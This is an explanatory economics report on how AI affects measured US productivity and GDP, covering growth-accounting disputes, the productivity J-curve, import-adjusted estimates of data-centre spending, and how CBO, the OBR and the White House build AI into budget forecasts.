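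Luck argues that the results rule out effects large enough to move whole industries by 2024, and that current forecasts assume such effects. The first claim is reasonable, but the second is overstated. CBO added 0.1 percentage point a year for AI to a forecast that begins in 2026, and Arnon expected AI to add only 0.01 point to TFP growth in 2025. Both are compatible with finding no effect in 2024. The CSIS results are evidence against treating the recent pickup as an AI trend that will continue, but they provide very little evidence about what AI will add from 2026 onwards.

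Li's comparison goes up to 2025 and still finds no general relationship, which makes it a somewhat stronger reason for doubt. However, it covers broad sectors, and AI agents had only begun to spread by 2025.

### The case that AI is already visible

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, a paper with a co-author at Imperial College London, reach the opposite conclusion. They treat AI as a new kind of software and divide its contribution to labour productivity into two parts:

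production effect = software industries' share of output × TFP growth in those industries

use effect = software capital's share of income × growth of software capital per hour worked

From 2017 to 2024, software industries produced 6.3% of output in the US nonfarm business sector, and their total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 5.6% a year, which added 0.37 percentage point to the sector's annual productivity growth (the production effect). Software capital earned 6.9% of the sector's income and grew by almost 10% a year per hour worked, which added another 0.67 point (the use effect). Together, the two effects account for about half of the sector's 2.0% annual productivity growth. Software contributed only 0.4 point a year from 2012 to 2017, and the increase in its contribution accounts for about half of the acceleration in productivity growth between the two periods.

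The software industry is already large, which is a good reason to expect AI to affect national productivity sooner than earlier technologies did. Bontadini and colleagues make this argument by comparing software with steam power, which took about a century to reach a similar share of the economy.

The calculation is a weak test of whether AI has already affected productivity, because it counts all software as AI, including payroll systems and video games. Most of the 2017–24 period also came before ChatGPT. Bontadini and colleagues say that a definitive answer would need further research. Software had already contributed 0.4 point in the earlier period, which suggests that at most the other 0.6 point was new, and AI was only one reason firms invested more in software.

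The different definitions explain much of the conflict with CSIS. Software can contribute a great deal to national productivity even if the industries most exposed to generative AI haven't sped up more than others.

Bontadini and colleagues also estimate that AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to US productivity growth in the long run. In their model, faster progress in producing software, research, designs and similar assets also leads other firms to use more of them:

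extra productivity growth = *g* × (*w* + *s* ÷ *l*)

Here *g* is how much faster TFP grows in producing these assets than elsewhere, *w* is the assets' share of output, *s* is their share of income and *l* is labour's share of income. For example, if *w* and *s* are both 10%, *l* is 60% and *g* is 3 percentage points, productivity grows by an extra 0.8 percentage points a year, of which 0.5 points come from the additional use of the assets.

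Adding the full 1 point to the 2.0% growth of 2017–24 would probably count much of that point twice, because software already contributed about 1 point to growth in those years. The overlap is not exact because the long-run estimate covers more than software.

### What counts as AI's contribution

Two thirds of the software contribution comes from capital deepening, which does not raise TFP. So whether a study finds AI in the statistics depends partly on whether it counts AI investment. Rearranging Li's figures shows how much difference this makes.

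| Percentage points a year | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening and utilisation | about 0.7 | 1.3 | about 0.6 |
| Workers' skills and experience (remainder) | about 0.3 | 0.5 | about 0.2 |
| TFP | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Labour productivity | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

If TFP would otherwise have kept growing by 0.5% a year, AI can explain at most 0.2 percentage points of the pickup through TFP. Adding all the extra capital deepening and utilisation would raise that limit to about 0.8 points, but this is far too high because it includes utilisation and much of the capital has nothing to do with AI.

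Capital deepening can rise without extra investment, because capital per hour grows faster when growth in hours slows by more than growth in capital. CSIS finds that growth in capital has slowed since 2013–2019, which seems to conflict with Li's table, but growth in hours has slowed too, so both can be right. If capital's share of income is one third and capital growth is unchanged, a 1.3-point slowdown in hours growth adds about 0.4 point to capital deepening.

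Growth accounting also assumes that equipment earns a normal return. A company that fills a data centre with chips adds to capital deepening even if few customers want what the chips produce, and the shortfall in output then lowers TFP. The contribution of AI capital therefore mostly reflects how much firms have spent, while TFP shows whether the spending was worthwhile, often years later. The San Francisco Fed notes that labour productivity also grew faster than TFP from mid-1996, early in the computer boom, so today's gap between them could precede larger gains.

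### The productivity J-curve

Weak TFP growth could also mean that the statistics miss some of what firms are building. To use AI well, a firm has to train its staff and redesign how they work. National accounts count the wages for this work as a cost but do not count the improved organisation as an asset, although they would count a new office building. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve.

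Syverson explains that it comes from two errors. At first, output looks too low because it leaves out the new intangible capital. Later, that capital helps to produce ordinary goods and services, and since it is missing from measured inputs, TFP looks too high. In simplified form:

measured TFP growth ≈ true TFP growth + (*r* × Δ*U* − Δ*I*) ÷ *Y*

*U* is the stock of unrecorded intangible capital, and *r* is what each unit of it adds to output in a year. *I* is unrecorded investment, *Y* is measured output, and Δ means the change from the previous year.

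A hypothetical economy with a fixed number of workers and machines and no technological progress produces 100 units a year. For three years it uses 2 units' worth of work to reorganise around AI, and each unit of the resulting intangible capital then raises annual output by 0.2 units.

| Year | Unrecorded investment | Intangible capital at start of year | Measured output | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
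| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 98.0 | −2.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 98.4 | +0.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 98.8 | +0.4% |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 101.2 | +2.4% |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | 101.2 | 0.0% |

True TFP growth is zero throughout. The jump in year 4 comes mostly from people moving back to work that the statistics count. A forecast that extended year 1's growth would be far too pessimistic, and one that extended year 4's would be far too optimistic. The lasting gain is a 1.2% increase in the level of output.

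Brynjolfsson believes the United States is moving from the investment phase into a "harvest phase", which corresponds to year 4. For that to be true, unrecorded investment must no longer be growing quickly. But so few firms use AI, and so few workers use it daily, that this investment is more likely still rising. In that case measured TFP growth understates actual growth, which would fit the weak recent figures better than a harvest phase would.

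The J-curve is hard to test, however. Slow measured growth can be read as the early dip and fast growth as the later gains, so almost any result fits the idea unless there are separate data on training and reorganisation. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that there might be a J-curve for AI or "Maybe not", as Ma reported. Syverson thinks it is too early to say where on the curve AI is. For earlier technologies, Syverson and co-authors found that measured productivity could be too low for well over a decade and that the total error could exceed 10% of measured productivity.

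### How much of the pickup a baseline includes

A forecaster can work out how much recent growth a baseline contains without settling these disputes, because the amount depends on the forecasting method. The table uses the changes in Li's figures (a 1.0-point rise in labour productivity growth and a 0.2-point rise in TFP growth) and the assumption that the faster growth has lasted three and a half years.

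| How the forecaster sets the trend | Recent pickup included in the baseline |
|---|---|
| Average TFP growth over 25 years | 0.03 point a year |
| Average labour productivity growth over 25 years | 0.14 point |
| Filter with a gain of 0.1, applied to labour productivity | 0.3 point |
| Labour productivity growth since 2023, extended unchanged | 1.0 point |

If AI caused the whole pickup and the faster growth continues, these figures are the amount to subtract from an estimate of AI's effect, because the baseline already includes it. If the cause was temporary, the baseline is too high by these amounts.

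CBO's method is closest to the one in the first row, although CBO weights its average and measures TFP differently. Its baseline therefore includes very little of the recent pickup, whatever caused it. A forecast that extends growth since 2023 includes the whole pickup. That is already more than most economists expect AI to add in a decade of adoption, so adding extra growth for AI would make sense only if AI's contribution were about to become much larger than anything now visible in the data.

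## How much data-centre spending adds to GDP

Spending on AI raises GDP before AI makes anyone more productive. When a company builds a data centre, statisticians count the construction, equipment and software as output straight away, even if the building later stands empty. A near-term forecast can therefore include a large amount of AI spending but no productivity gain from it.

### From gross spending to net contribution

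National accountants add up GDP by type of buyer:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Data-centre spending counts towards GDP as investment, which covers structures, equipment, software and research. Statisticians subtract imports from GDP because investment and the other components already include them. If an American company buys a $3 million server from Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $3 million and GDP stays the same.

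Analysts quoted in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) estimated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026. But the same equipment also added to investment or inventories, so growth would not have been 1.5 points higher without those imports.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), puts the cost of installing a rack of 72 AI chips at about $4.5 million, including its share of the land, building, power and cooling. The rack itself accounts for roughly two thirds of that. If the rack is imported and everything else is produced in the US, the installation adds at most $1.5 million to US GDP.

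AI spending can also displace other investment. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) summarises an analysis by Goldman Sachs economists, who describe three ways this happens. Companies cut other technology budgets to pay for AI, data centres outbid other projects for builders, and heavy borrowing by technology companies makes credit more expensive for other borrowers. The last effect is small so far, perhaps $10 billion of lost investment.

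The table shows a hypothetical rise in AI investment from $400 billion to $600 billion a year in a $32 trillion economy. The $600 billion is Goldman's estimate for 2026, about 2% of GDP. Imports offset 55% of the increase, the combined share in Federal Reserve estimates for the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The $30 billion of displaced investment is an assumption, three times Goldman's figure for borrowing costs alone.

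| Step | Billions of dollars | Percentage points of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in AI investment | +200 | +0.6 |
| Imported equipment | −110 | −0.3 |
| Other domestic investment displaced | −30 | −0.1 |
| Net contribution | +60 | +0.2 |

The amount displaced is the least certain number in the table. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, Knightley (2026) reports that business investment outside computers and software was lower than a year earlier for six quarters in a row, up to early 2026. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) blames AI for pulling construction workers away from other projects. But some of the decline has other causes. Factory construction, for example, fell as federal subsidies for chip plants ended. If AI did cause most of the decline, the net contribution of data-centre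 spending to GDP could be close to zero or negative, because imported servers would have replaced buildings that Americans would have built.

### Why estimates range from most of growth to almost none

In the best-known estimate, the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025, though it was only 4% of GDP. Without it, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% (Fortune, 2025).

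Furman's calculation does not subtract imports. It also rests on the assumption that if companies had not increased their spending on equipment and software, the money and workers would have gone unused. Prajakta Bhide of the research firm MRB Partners rejects that assumption. In an interview quoted by GlobeSt (2026), Bhide called the idea that GDP would have slumped without AI spending "simply not true".

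The categories are also broader than AI. Knightley points out that information-processing equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments, and software includes all the kinds companies already bought or wrote before generative AI. Wells (2026), *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, in the Richmond Fed's magazine, nevertheless attributed the 92% to "AI investments".

A share of growth also changes when statisticians revise total growth. In the data Carpinelli and colleagues used, GDP grew at an average annual rate of 1.6% in the first half of 2025, so the 92% share from equipment and software was about 1.5 percentage points. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows revised growth of 0.1% in the first quarter and 4.0% in the second, an average of about 2%. If the contribution of equipment and software did not change, its share falls to roughly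 70%, and growth without it rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%.

The St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton, 2026) uses a wider definition than Furman's, adding up equipment, software, research and data-centre construction. It also doesn't subtract imports, and it uses the same counterfactual as Furman's. Gizmodo reports the result as 39% of growth in the third quarter of 2025, although the study's abstract describes the first nine months. The share is much lower than Furman's despite the wider definition, mainly because total growth was much faster after the weak start to the year.

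Carpinelli and colleagues find that technology investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025, but just under 0.3 point after subtracting imports. The net contribution was 0.6 point in the second quarter and 0.2 point in the third. Over the three quarters, it made up about 20% of growth.

The lowest estimate is from Goldman Sachs, whose chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* explains Goldman's reasoning, which is that imports offset the investment entirely, but disagrees with the conclusion. Carpinelli and colleagues probably got a higher result than Goldman because they count all software, most of which needs no imported parts.

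Official statistics may subtract too much for imported servers when calculating GDP. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but Asian factories make them, and the price of an imported server includes Nvidia's design work and profit. Unless the accounts record that work as an American export, subtracting the full price removes some American output from GDP. Goldman tried to correct for such problems in September 2025 using company revenues. It found that AI had added $160 billion to the economy since 2022, or 0.3 point a year, of which official GDP showed only $45 billion, or 0.1 point a year, as Fortune (2025) reported. Even 0.3 point is far below Furman's figure, though it covers a longer period, including years before the boom.

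The Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, take an intermediate approach. They add up software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. The accounts don't separate a company's imported servers from a household's imported laptops, so they scale the imports down by the share of capital goods in trade. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results:

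| Percentage points of annualised growth | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Net contribution | 0.14 | 0.73 |

The net contribution was five times as large in the later quarter shown, mostly because investment grew faster. Imports can also arrive in one quarter and enter the investment figures in the next, so an average over several quarters is safer than any single one. The contribution's share of GDP growth is even less stable. In late 2025, when the economy grew at a revised rate of 0.2%, the 0.14-point contribution was about 70% of growth. In early 2026, the 0.73-point contribution was about 35%.

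Knightley's estimates for the year to the second quarter of 2026 show how much depends on definitions, because all three use the same data.

| What Knightley counts | Share of GDP growth |
|---|---|
| All information-processing equipment, software and data centres | 50% |
| Computers and software only | 44% |
| Computers, software and data centres, minus net imports | 36% |

Knightley considers the last row the fairest and rounds it down to about a third, since some of the spending is unrelated to AI. Leaving aside the possible undercounting of American design work, even a third is more likely to be too high than too low, because the calculation doesn't account for displaced investment.

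GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, the latest for which figures are available, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew by 5.8%, but that measure does not subtract imports, so it overstates growth in American production during an import boom. Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported that investment in information-processing equipment rose at a rate of 37.4% in the first estimate. James Hamilton, in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), judged the investment's net contribution "more modest" because so much of the equipment was imported. The biggest change from the previous quarter was in inventories.

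The import-adjusted estimates suggest that AI spending has recently added between zero and about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. Furman's 92% correctly describes which kinds of spending grew in early 2025, but it is a poor guide to how much lower GDP would have been without AI.

### What near-term forecasts already contain

Growth forecasts can already include AI spending, because forecasters see companies' announced plans. In August 2025, Pantheon Macroeconomics estimated that AI spending had added half a percentage point to growth in the first half of the year, and it expected "a similar boost" into 2026 because of Big Tech's spending plans (Fortune, 2025). Goldman's forecast for the second quarter of 2026 also assumed strong spending on AI equipment, so adding AI spending to either forecast would count it twice.

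Forecasts for the current quarter include AI spending almost automatically because they use monthly data on construction, equipment and trade. Chinn (2026), *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, collects estimates of about 2.9% growth for the fourth quarter of 2026.

AI spending pushes growth above or below a forecast only when it differs from what the forecaster expected. Economists had predicted growth of 3% for the third quarter of 2026. The first official estimate was 3.4%, and the second was 4.3%, partly because of higher investment in AI and software. Although AI investment was booming, growth exceeded the forecast by only 1.3 points, and part of that came from consumers and other sources.

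Morgan Stanley expected capital spending by the five largest cloud companies to exceed $800 billion in 2026 and reach $1.1 trillion in 2027, according to Ip (2026), *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy*. *BofA says you’ll be 10x more productive with AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes another projection of $658 billion for 2026. Forecasters who all include "the announced plans" may therefore still include quite different amounts.

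These totals also overstate American AI investment. They include data centres abroad, land (which is not newly produced output) and assets such as Amazon's warehouses. Servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, according to Soto and colleagues. But the totals exclude some data centres that the companies lease.

The next table shows how different levels of spending in 2027 would change a forecast that assumed Morgan Stanley's $1.1 trillion. It assumes that half of any difference in spending occurs in the United States, roughly the country's share of the world's data-centre capacity, and that imports offset 55% of that US spending. It ignores displaced investment and price changes and holds GDP at $32 trillion.

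| Spending in 2027 | Change from $800 billion in 2026 | Contribution to US growth | Growth relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3 trillion | +$500 billion | +0.35 point | +0.14 point |
| $1.1 trillion | +$300 billion | +0.21 point | none |
| $900 billion | +$100 billion | +0.07 point | −0.14 point |
| $800 billion | none | none | −0.21 point |
| $600 billion | −$200 billion | −0.14 point | −0.35 point |

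If spending were $900 billion, AI would still add to growth, but the forecast would be too high. Spending of $800 billion, the same as the previous year, would still support a great deal of output and employment but would add nothing to growth, because growth measures the change in output from one year to the next. A fall to $600 billion would subtract from growth. To keep contributing 0.21 percentage points to growth each year, spending would have to rise by another $300 billion every year.

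Spending can also exceed the plan without raising real GDP. Baker reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades. If a company goes over budget because chips cost more, it has bought no extra equipment.

### After the spending levels off

AI's contribution to GDP could keep growing after construction stops growing, because companies sell services from the finished data centres. Carpinelli and colleagues find that cloud companies charge between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent the $4.5 million rack. They conclude that yearly revenue from new data centres could be about as large as the investment in them.

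Only sales to final users add directly to GDP. These include household subscriptions, exports, government purchases and computing for research. When an ordinary business pays for AI, GDP rises only if the business then produces more. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that final users buy a large share, but they have no data on it. Knightley cites bank records suggesting that only 2–3% of American households pay for AI tools. Much of the later gain therefore depends on productivity.

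If spending fell sharply, imports would fall too, so a $200 billion cut in the table lowers US output by only $45 billion. Builders could also return to other projects. Ip therefore suggests that an AI investment bust might not hurt so much.

A weak stock market could reduce growth more. Rising technology shares have made households richer, and Knightley estimates that the extra consumer spending is worth about 0.44% of GDP. In *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn calculated that if household wealth did not grow in 2026 after inflation, GDP growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower. That is more than four times the direct effect of the $200 billion cut. A forecast that assumes continued AI investment may also assume that share prices will keep rising.

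## How budget offices write AI into official forecasts

Governments plan taxes and spending years ahead, so budget offices have to decide how much growth to expect from AI before there is enough productivity data to know. Two of them have explicitly included AI in their forecasts. CBO added it in February 2026 and left its growth forecast for most of the decade almost unchanged. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) included it in November 2025 while cutting its forecast. Readers can't tell from the headline growth rate in either forecast that AI is included.

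### CBO's tenth of a point

According to CSIS, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) first adjusted its baseline for AI when it added 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in business-sector total factor productivity. In an explanation quoted by Quartz, CBO said it expects "the generative AI applications currently in production" to make businesses more efficient and better organised, but only gradually, because firms typically take years to fit such technologies into their work.

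This reasoning covers only part of what AI might do by 2036. CBO finalised its economic forecast on 3 December 2025, so the applications "in production" were those of late 2025. Acemoglu also estimated the economic effect of existing AI spreading, and his result is close to CBO's.

By 2036, CBO's adjustment should make GDP about 1% larger. Adding 0.1 percentage point to annual TFP growth in the business sector for ten years raises the sector's TFP by about 1%. Since the sector is three quarters of the economy, this directly adds about 0.75% to GDP, and additional investment adds the rest. The total is proportional to the result in Dynan and colleagues' scenario, where five times as much extra TFP growth makes GDP about 5% larger after a decade.

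### Why projected growth hardly moved

Adding AI alone would have raised CBO's forecast of GDP growth by about 0.1 percentage point a year. But in its summary of the February outlook, CBO (2026) describes growth after 2026 as "generally the same" as in its January 2025 forecast, so its other changes must have lowered the forecast by about as much as AI raised it.

CBO expects less immigration than before, which slows the growth of the labour force. It also expects higher tariffs to reduce productivity for a while, as the economy shifts workers and equipment into making goods that it used to import more cheaply. The 2025 tax and spending law counters these effects by encouraging work and investment.

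Slow employment growth makes CBO's forecast unusually dependent on productivity. In January, CBO (2026) projected that employers would add an average of only 31,000 jobs a month in 2027 and 42,000 in 2028. That would increase the roughly 160 million payroll jobs by 0.2% to 0.3% a year. CBO also projected real GDP growth of 1.8% in both years, so about 1.5 percentage points would have to come from higher output per job.

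Think tanks' summaries of CBO's forecast can give opposite impressions of AI's role. The Tax Foundation lists AI among the reasons for faster growth. AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* mentions the boost from AI but adds that lower immigration leaves growth at just 1.8%. Both descriptions are reasonable, because AI raises growth compared with the same forecast without AI, but the forecast for most years is no higher than the previous one.

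### A lower British forecast that includes AI

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) prepares the official forecasts for the UK government's budgets. In November 2025 it cut its forecast of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0% a year, which lowers its forecast of output per hour by about 1.5% after five years. It still counted AI among the reasons to expect productivity growth to pick up. Its briefing paper *Forecasting productivity* (2025), published with the budget forecast, sets out the central projection and several alternatives.

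The OBR's new forecast for productivity growth is lower than its previous one, but it still expects growth to pick up from the weak rate of recent years.

The overlap arithmetic shows what a cut can hide:

change in baseline = change in no-AI trend + change in AI contribution

The baseline fell by 0.3 percentage points. If the OBR also raised AI's contribution, its trend without AI must have fallen by more than that. The next table uses hypothetical AI contributions and assumes that the earlier forecast included none.

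| AI in the new forecast | No-AI trend in the new forecast | Fall in the no-AI trend from 1.3% |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0% | 0.3 point |
| 0.1 point | 0.9% | 0.4 point |
| 0.2 point | 0.8% | 0.5 point |
| 0.3 point | 0.7% | 0.6 point |

In the last row, the forecaster has become much more optimistic about AI and more pessimistic about growth without it. Jones's business-as-usual scenario describes this pattern, in which a new technology replaces the fading contribution of older ones. But the no-AI trend can also weaken for many other reasons, such as low investment or barriers to trade.

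A reader who took the cut as a sign of doubt about AI could easily count AI's effect twice. The OECD's lowest estimate of what AI will add to annual labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries, which include Britain, is 0.4 percentage points. Adding all of that to the new 1.0% baseline gives 1.4%, which is higher than the old forecast. If the baseline already includes 0.2 points from AI, only the remaining 0.2 should be added, for a total of 1.2%, assuming the forecaster has the no-AI trend right.

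### Adding scenarios to CBO's baseline

Dynan and colleagues avoid this mistake by defining their four scenarios for the next thirty years as effects of AI beyond those in CBO's projections. In the table, the gross contribution for the first decade is the extra TFP growth plus CBO's own 0.1 point, assuming CBO's no-AI trend is right.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth, points a year | Gross AI contribution in the first decade | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income |
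|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | None | Everyone, in proportion to income |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | None | The top fifth |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2% | The top fifth |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

Dynan and colleagues offer the scenarios as illustrations and don't assign them probabilities. They leave out the case in which AI only offsets weaker growth from other sources, because it would raise no major new budget issues.

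CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. In the first scenario, an extra half point of TFP growth lowers the final figure by 39 percentage points, to about 136%. That extra growth is five times what CBO already assumes AI will add, and comes on top of it, but it would prevent only about half of the projected rise.

About 30 of the 39 points come from government spending that grows more slowly than GDP. Social Security, the federal pension programme, ties a new retiree's benefit to wages but afterwards raises it only in line with prices, so when wages grow faster, existing retirees' benefits shrink relative to the economy. Dynan and colleagues also assume that spending on defence and other programmes that Congress funds each year grows only with inflation for the first ten years. That spending falls from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

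Higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of the 39 points. The remaining 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, although higher interest rates offset part of that gain. CBO expects rates to rise by about as much as TFP growth does. If rates did not rise, debt would be another 12 points of GDP lower after thirty years.

The 39 points therefore partly result from the budget rules. Congress has usually kept revenue, defence spending and most smaller programmes fairly stable as a share of GDP over several decades. If it let all non-interest spending grow as fast as GDP, most of the improvement would disappear. Elmendorf made a similar point to Columbia Gorge News. He said growth from AI could improve the budget if the government did nothing about the disruption AI causes, but he did not expect that.

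A reader must subtract CBO's 0.1 point from another estimate of AI's contribution before using it in the same calculation. If a study finds that AI's gross contribution to business-sector TFP growth is 0.5 point a year for thirty years, and CBO's 0.1 point lasts as long, the amount to add is 0.4 point. Debt would then fall by about 31 points of GDP instead of 39, assuming the effect is proportional.

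But CBO has given no AI figure for years after 2036. If the AI effect in its forecast ends then, the amount to add rises to 0.5 point in the later decades, and the reduction in debt is between 31 and 39 points. So an overlap too small to notice in any one year can change the thirty-year debt projection by several per cent of GDP.

### What a tenth of a point is worth to the budget

A lasting change of 0.1 percentage point in productivity growth changes US deficits by roughly $300 billion over ten years, according to CSIS, citing CBO's published analysis. Most of this comes from changes in tax revenue. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects revenue of 17.5% of GDP in 2026 and 17.8% in 2036. If GDP grew 0.1 point faster, the economy would produce about $2.3 trillion more over the ten years, and taxes at those rates would raise about $400 billion more. Higher benefits and interest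 rates would offset some of that revenue.

CBO regularly updates its estimates of how a weaker economy would affect deficits. CBO (2024) analysed four ways the economy could do worse than forecast, including productivity growth 0.1 percentage point slower each year. Each would add between $142 billion and $324 billion to deficits over 2025–2034. The 2026 edition, *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget*, gives a range of $166 billion to $379 billion for 2027–2036. Projected deficits for those years total $24.4 trillion, so an extra $300 billion would increase them by just over 1%.

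CBO's baseline already includes 0.1 percentage point of growth from AI, so its deficit projections already include roughly the savings that growth would produce. A government that wants to pay for a tax cut with growth from AI can therefore count only growth beyond that 0.1 point.

CSIS applies the same rule to the recent pickup in productivity. It estimates that borrowing would be $1.1 trillion higher over a decade if half of the productivity gain that came from slower growth in hours reversed, and $2.2 trillion higher if all of it did. At $300 billion per tenth of a percentage point, the larger figure implies a forecasting error of about 0.7 percentage points a year.

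CBO could make an error that large only if its baseline included 0.7 point of the recent pickup, which is unlikely. As calculated earlier, a 25-year average of TFP growth includes only about 0.03 point of it, and an average of labour productivity growth includes about 0.14 point. Adding the 0.1 point for AI brings the amount at risk to between 0.13 and 0.24 point a year, or about $400 billion to $700 billion over the decade.

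The $2.2 trillion is better understood as the cost of recent growth continuing unchanged. CBO's exposure may still be somewhat larger than the averages suggest. In its economic outlook, CBO expects higher interest rates partly because it expects productivity to grow faster than in the past decade.

*AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt* (Bove, 2026) also gives a figure of $2.2 trillion, but as the amount by which AI might reduce federal deficits. If that saving were spread over ten years, CBO's rule would again imply a change of about 0.7 point in annual productivity growth, this time an increase. Whether that increase comes on top of CBO's AI assumption would make a difference of about $300 billion.

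A saving of this kind also depends on what else AI changes. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper from July 2026, describes five ways in which AI could make the budget worse:

- People might live longer and draw pensions for more years.
- Displaced workers might need income support.
- Income might shift from wages to capital, which the government taxes less on average.
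- Interest rates might rise.
- An AI arms race might increase defence spending.

The working paper nevertheless finds that the assumed growth rate affects projected deficits by far the most.

### The White House's 3%

The Trump administration expects the economy to grow by 3.0% a year, compared with CBO's 1.8%. After ten years, the higher rate would make the economy about 12% larger. Based on Dynan and colleagues' estimates, business-sector TFP would have to grow about 1.2 percentage points a year faster than CBO projects to explain the whole gap, which is more than in their fourth scenario.

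Some of the gap comes from assumptions about policy. CBO assumes current tax and spending laws stay in place, whereas a president's budget normally assumes Congress adopts the president's proposals. The 3% rate is also higher than recent growth. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026), a chapter of its annual economic report, puts growth in the first three quarters of 2025 at an annual rate of 2.5%.

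AI is part of the White House's argument for faster growth. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) reported that the White House economic team expected deregulation and an AI "productivity miracle" to raise growth and reduce debt. In February 2026, Lawder and Cowan reported for Reuters that officials projected growth of 3–4% for the year, with predictions of more than 6% in the first quarter, as investment in factories and AI data centres rose.

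The administration names AI as a reason for its 3% growth forecast but does not say how much of that growth AI supplies, whereas CBO gives a figure of 0.1 point for AI. Officials also cite data-centre construction, which is unlikely to sustain 3% growth for ten years. Unless the administration publishes an amount for AI, the safest assumption is that its forecast already includes whatever gain officials expect. Adding an outside estimate would probably count much of that gain twice.

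Some officials have gone beyond 3%. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, head of the White House National Economic Council, forecast growth of 5% in 2027. In August, *Waiting for the Troika Mid-Session Review Forecast* (Chinn, 2026) found that GDP was instead following the average forecast from the *Wall Street Journal*'s April survey of economists. The fast third quarter came later, but a single quarter is weak evidence for a forecast of a year, let alone a decade.

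The growth assumption matters because the administration relies on it to control the debt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "with 3% growth, we grow our way out of this". At a conference in October, CBO director Phillip Swagel roughly estimated that real growth of 5–6% a year would be needed to stop debt from rising relative to GDP (Ma 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). The Penn Wharton Budget Model's estimate is 3.5–4% over a decade.

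A standard approximation explains Swagel's figure:

growth needed, before adjusting for inflation ≈ interest rate + primary deficit ÷ debt

CBO projects a primary deficit, which excludes interest payments, of 2.6% of GDP and debt of 101% of GDP in 2026. With an interest rate of 4.5%, the middle of Swagel's assumed range, the economy would need nominal growth of about 7.1% to keep debt from rising as a share of GDP. That is real growth of about 5% after subtracting 2% for inflation.

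The approximation holds the primary deficit constant as a share of GDP. Swagel's estimate may be too high, because faster growth would reduce that share under current budget rules, and a lower interest rate would reduce the growth needed. Even so, all three figures are far above CBO's 1.8%, and CBO's allowance for AI closes very little of the gap.

### Too low or premature

Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, would include a boost larger than 0.1 percentage point, but cautioned that nobody can know the right number. Most task-based estimates support a larger boost. CBO's stated reasoning also leaves out the better models and new uses that are likely over the next ten years.

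CBO aims to forecast the middle of the range of likely outcomes, which could also keep its AI figure low. Suppose AI had a 60% chance of adding 0.1 point a year, a 30% chance of adding 0.5 point and a 10% chance of adding 2 points. The middle outcome would be 0.1 point, but the average would be 0.41 point. A tenth of a point could therefore be a reasonable middle estimate but much lower than the average, which matters more for estimating expected borrowing.

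CSIS argues instead that the adjustment came too early, because none of its measures of AI use explains which industries' productivity accelerated up to 2024. Carollo and colleagues likewise find that AI's effects on national productivity appear small so far, and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. CSIS also warns that policymakers are counting on gains from AI to offset the costs of trade and immigration restrictions. If those gains don't appear, the restrictions will cost more than the forecast suggests.

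The industry results are only weak evidence against CBO's adjustment, because it is small and begins in 2026. A forecaster who waited until the effect was clearly visible would repeat the delay of the 1990s. A better objection is that CBO's long-run average may already include AI implicitly, in which case adding even 0.1 point would be too much.

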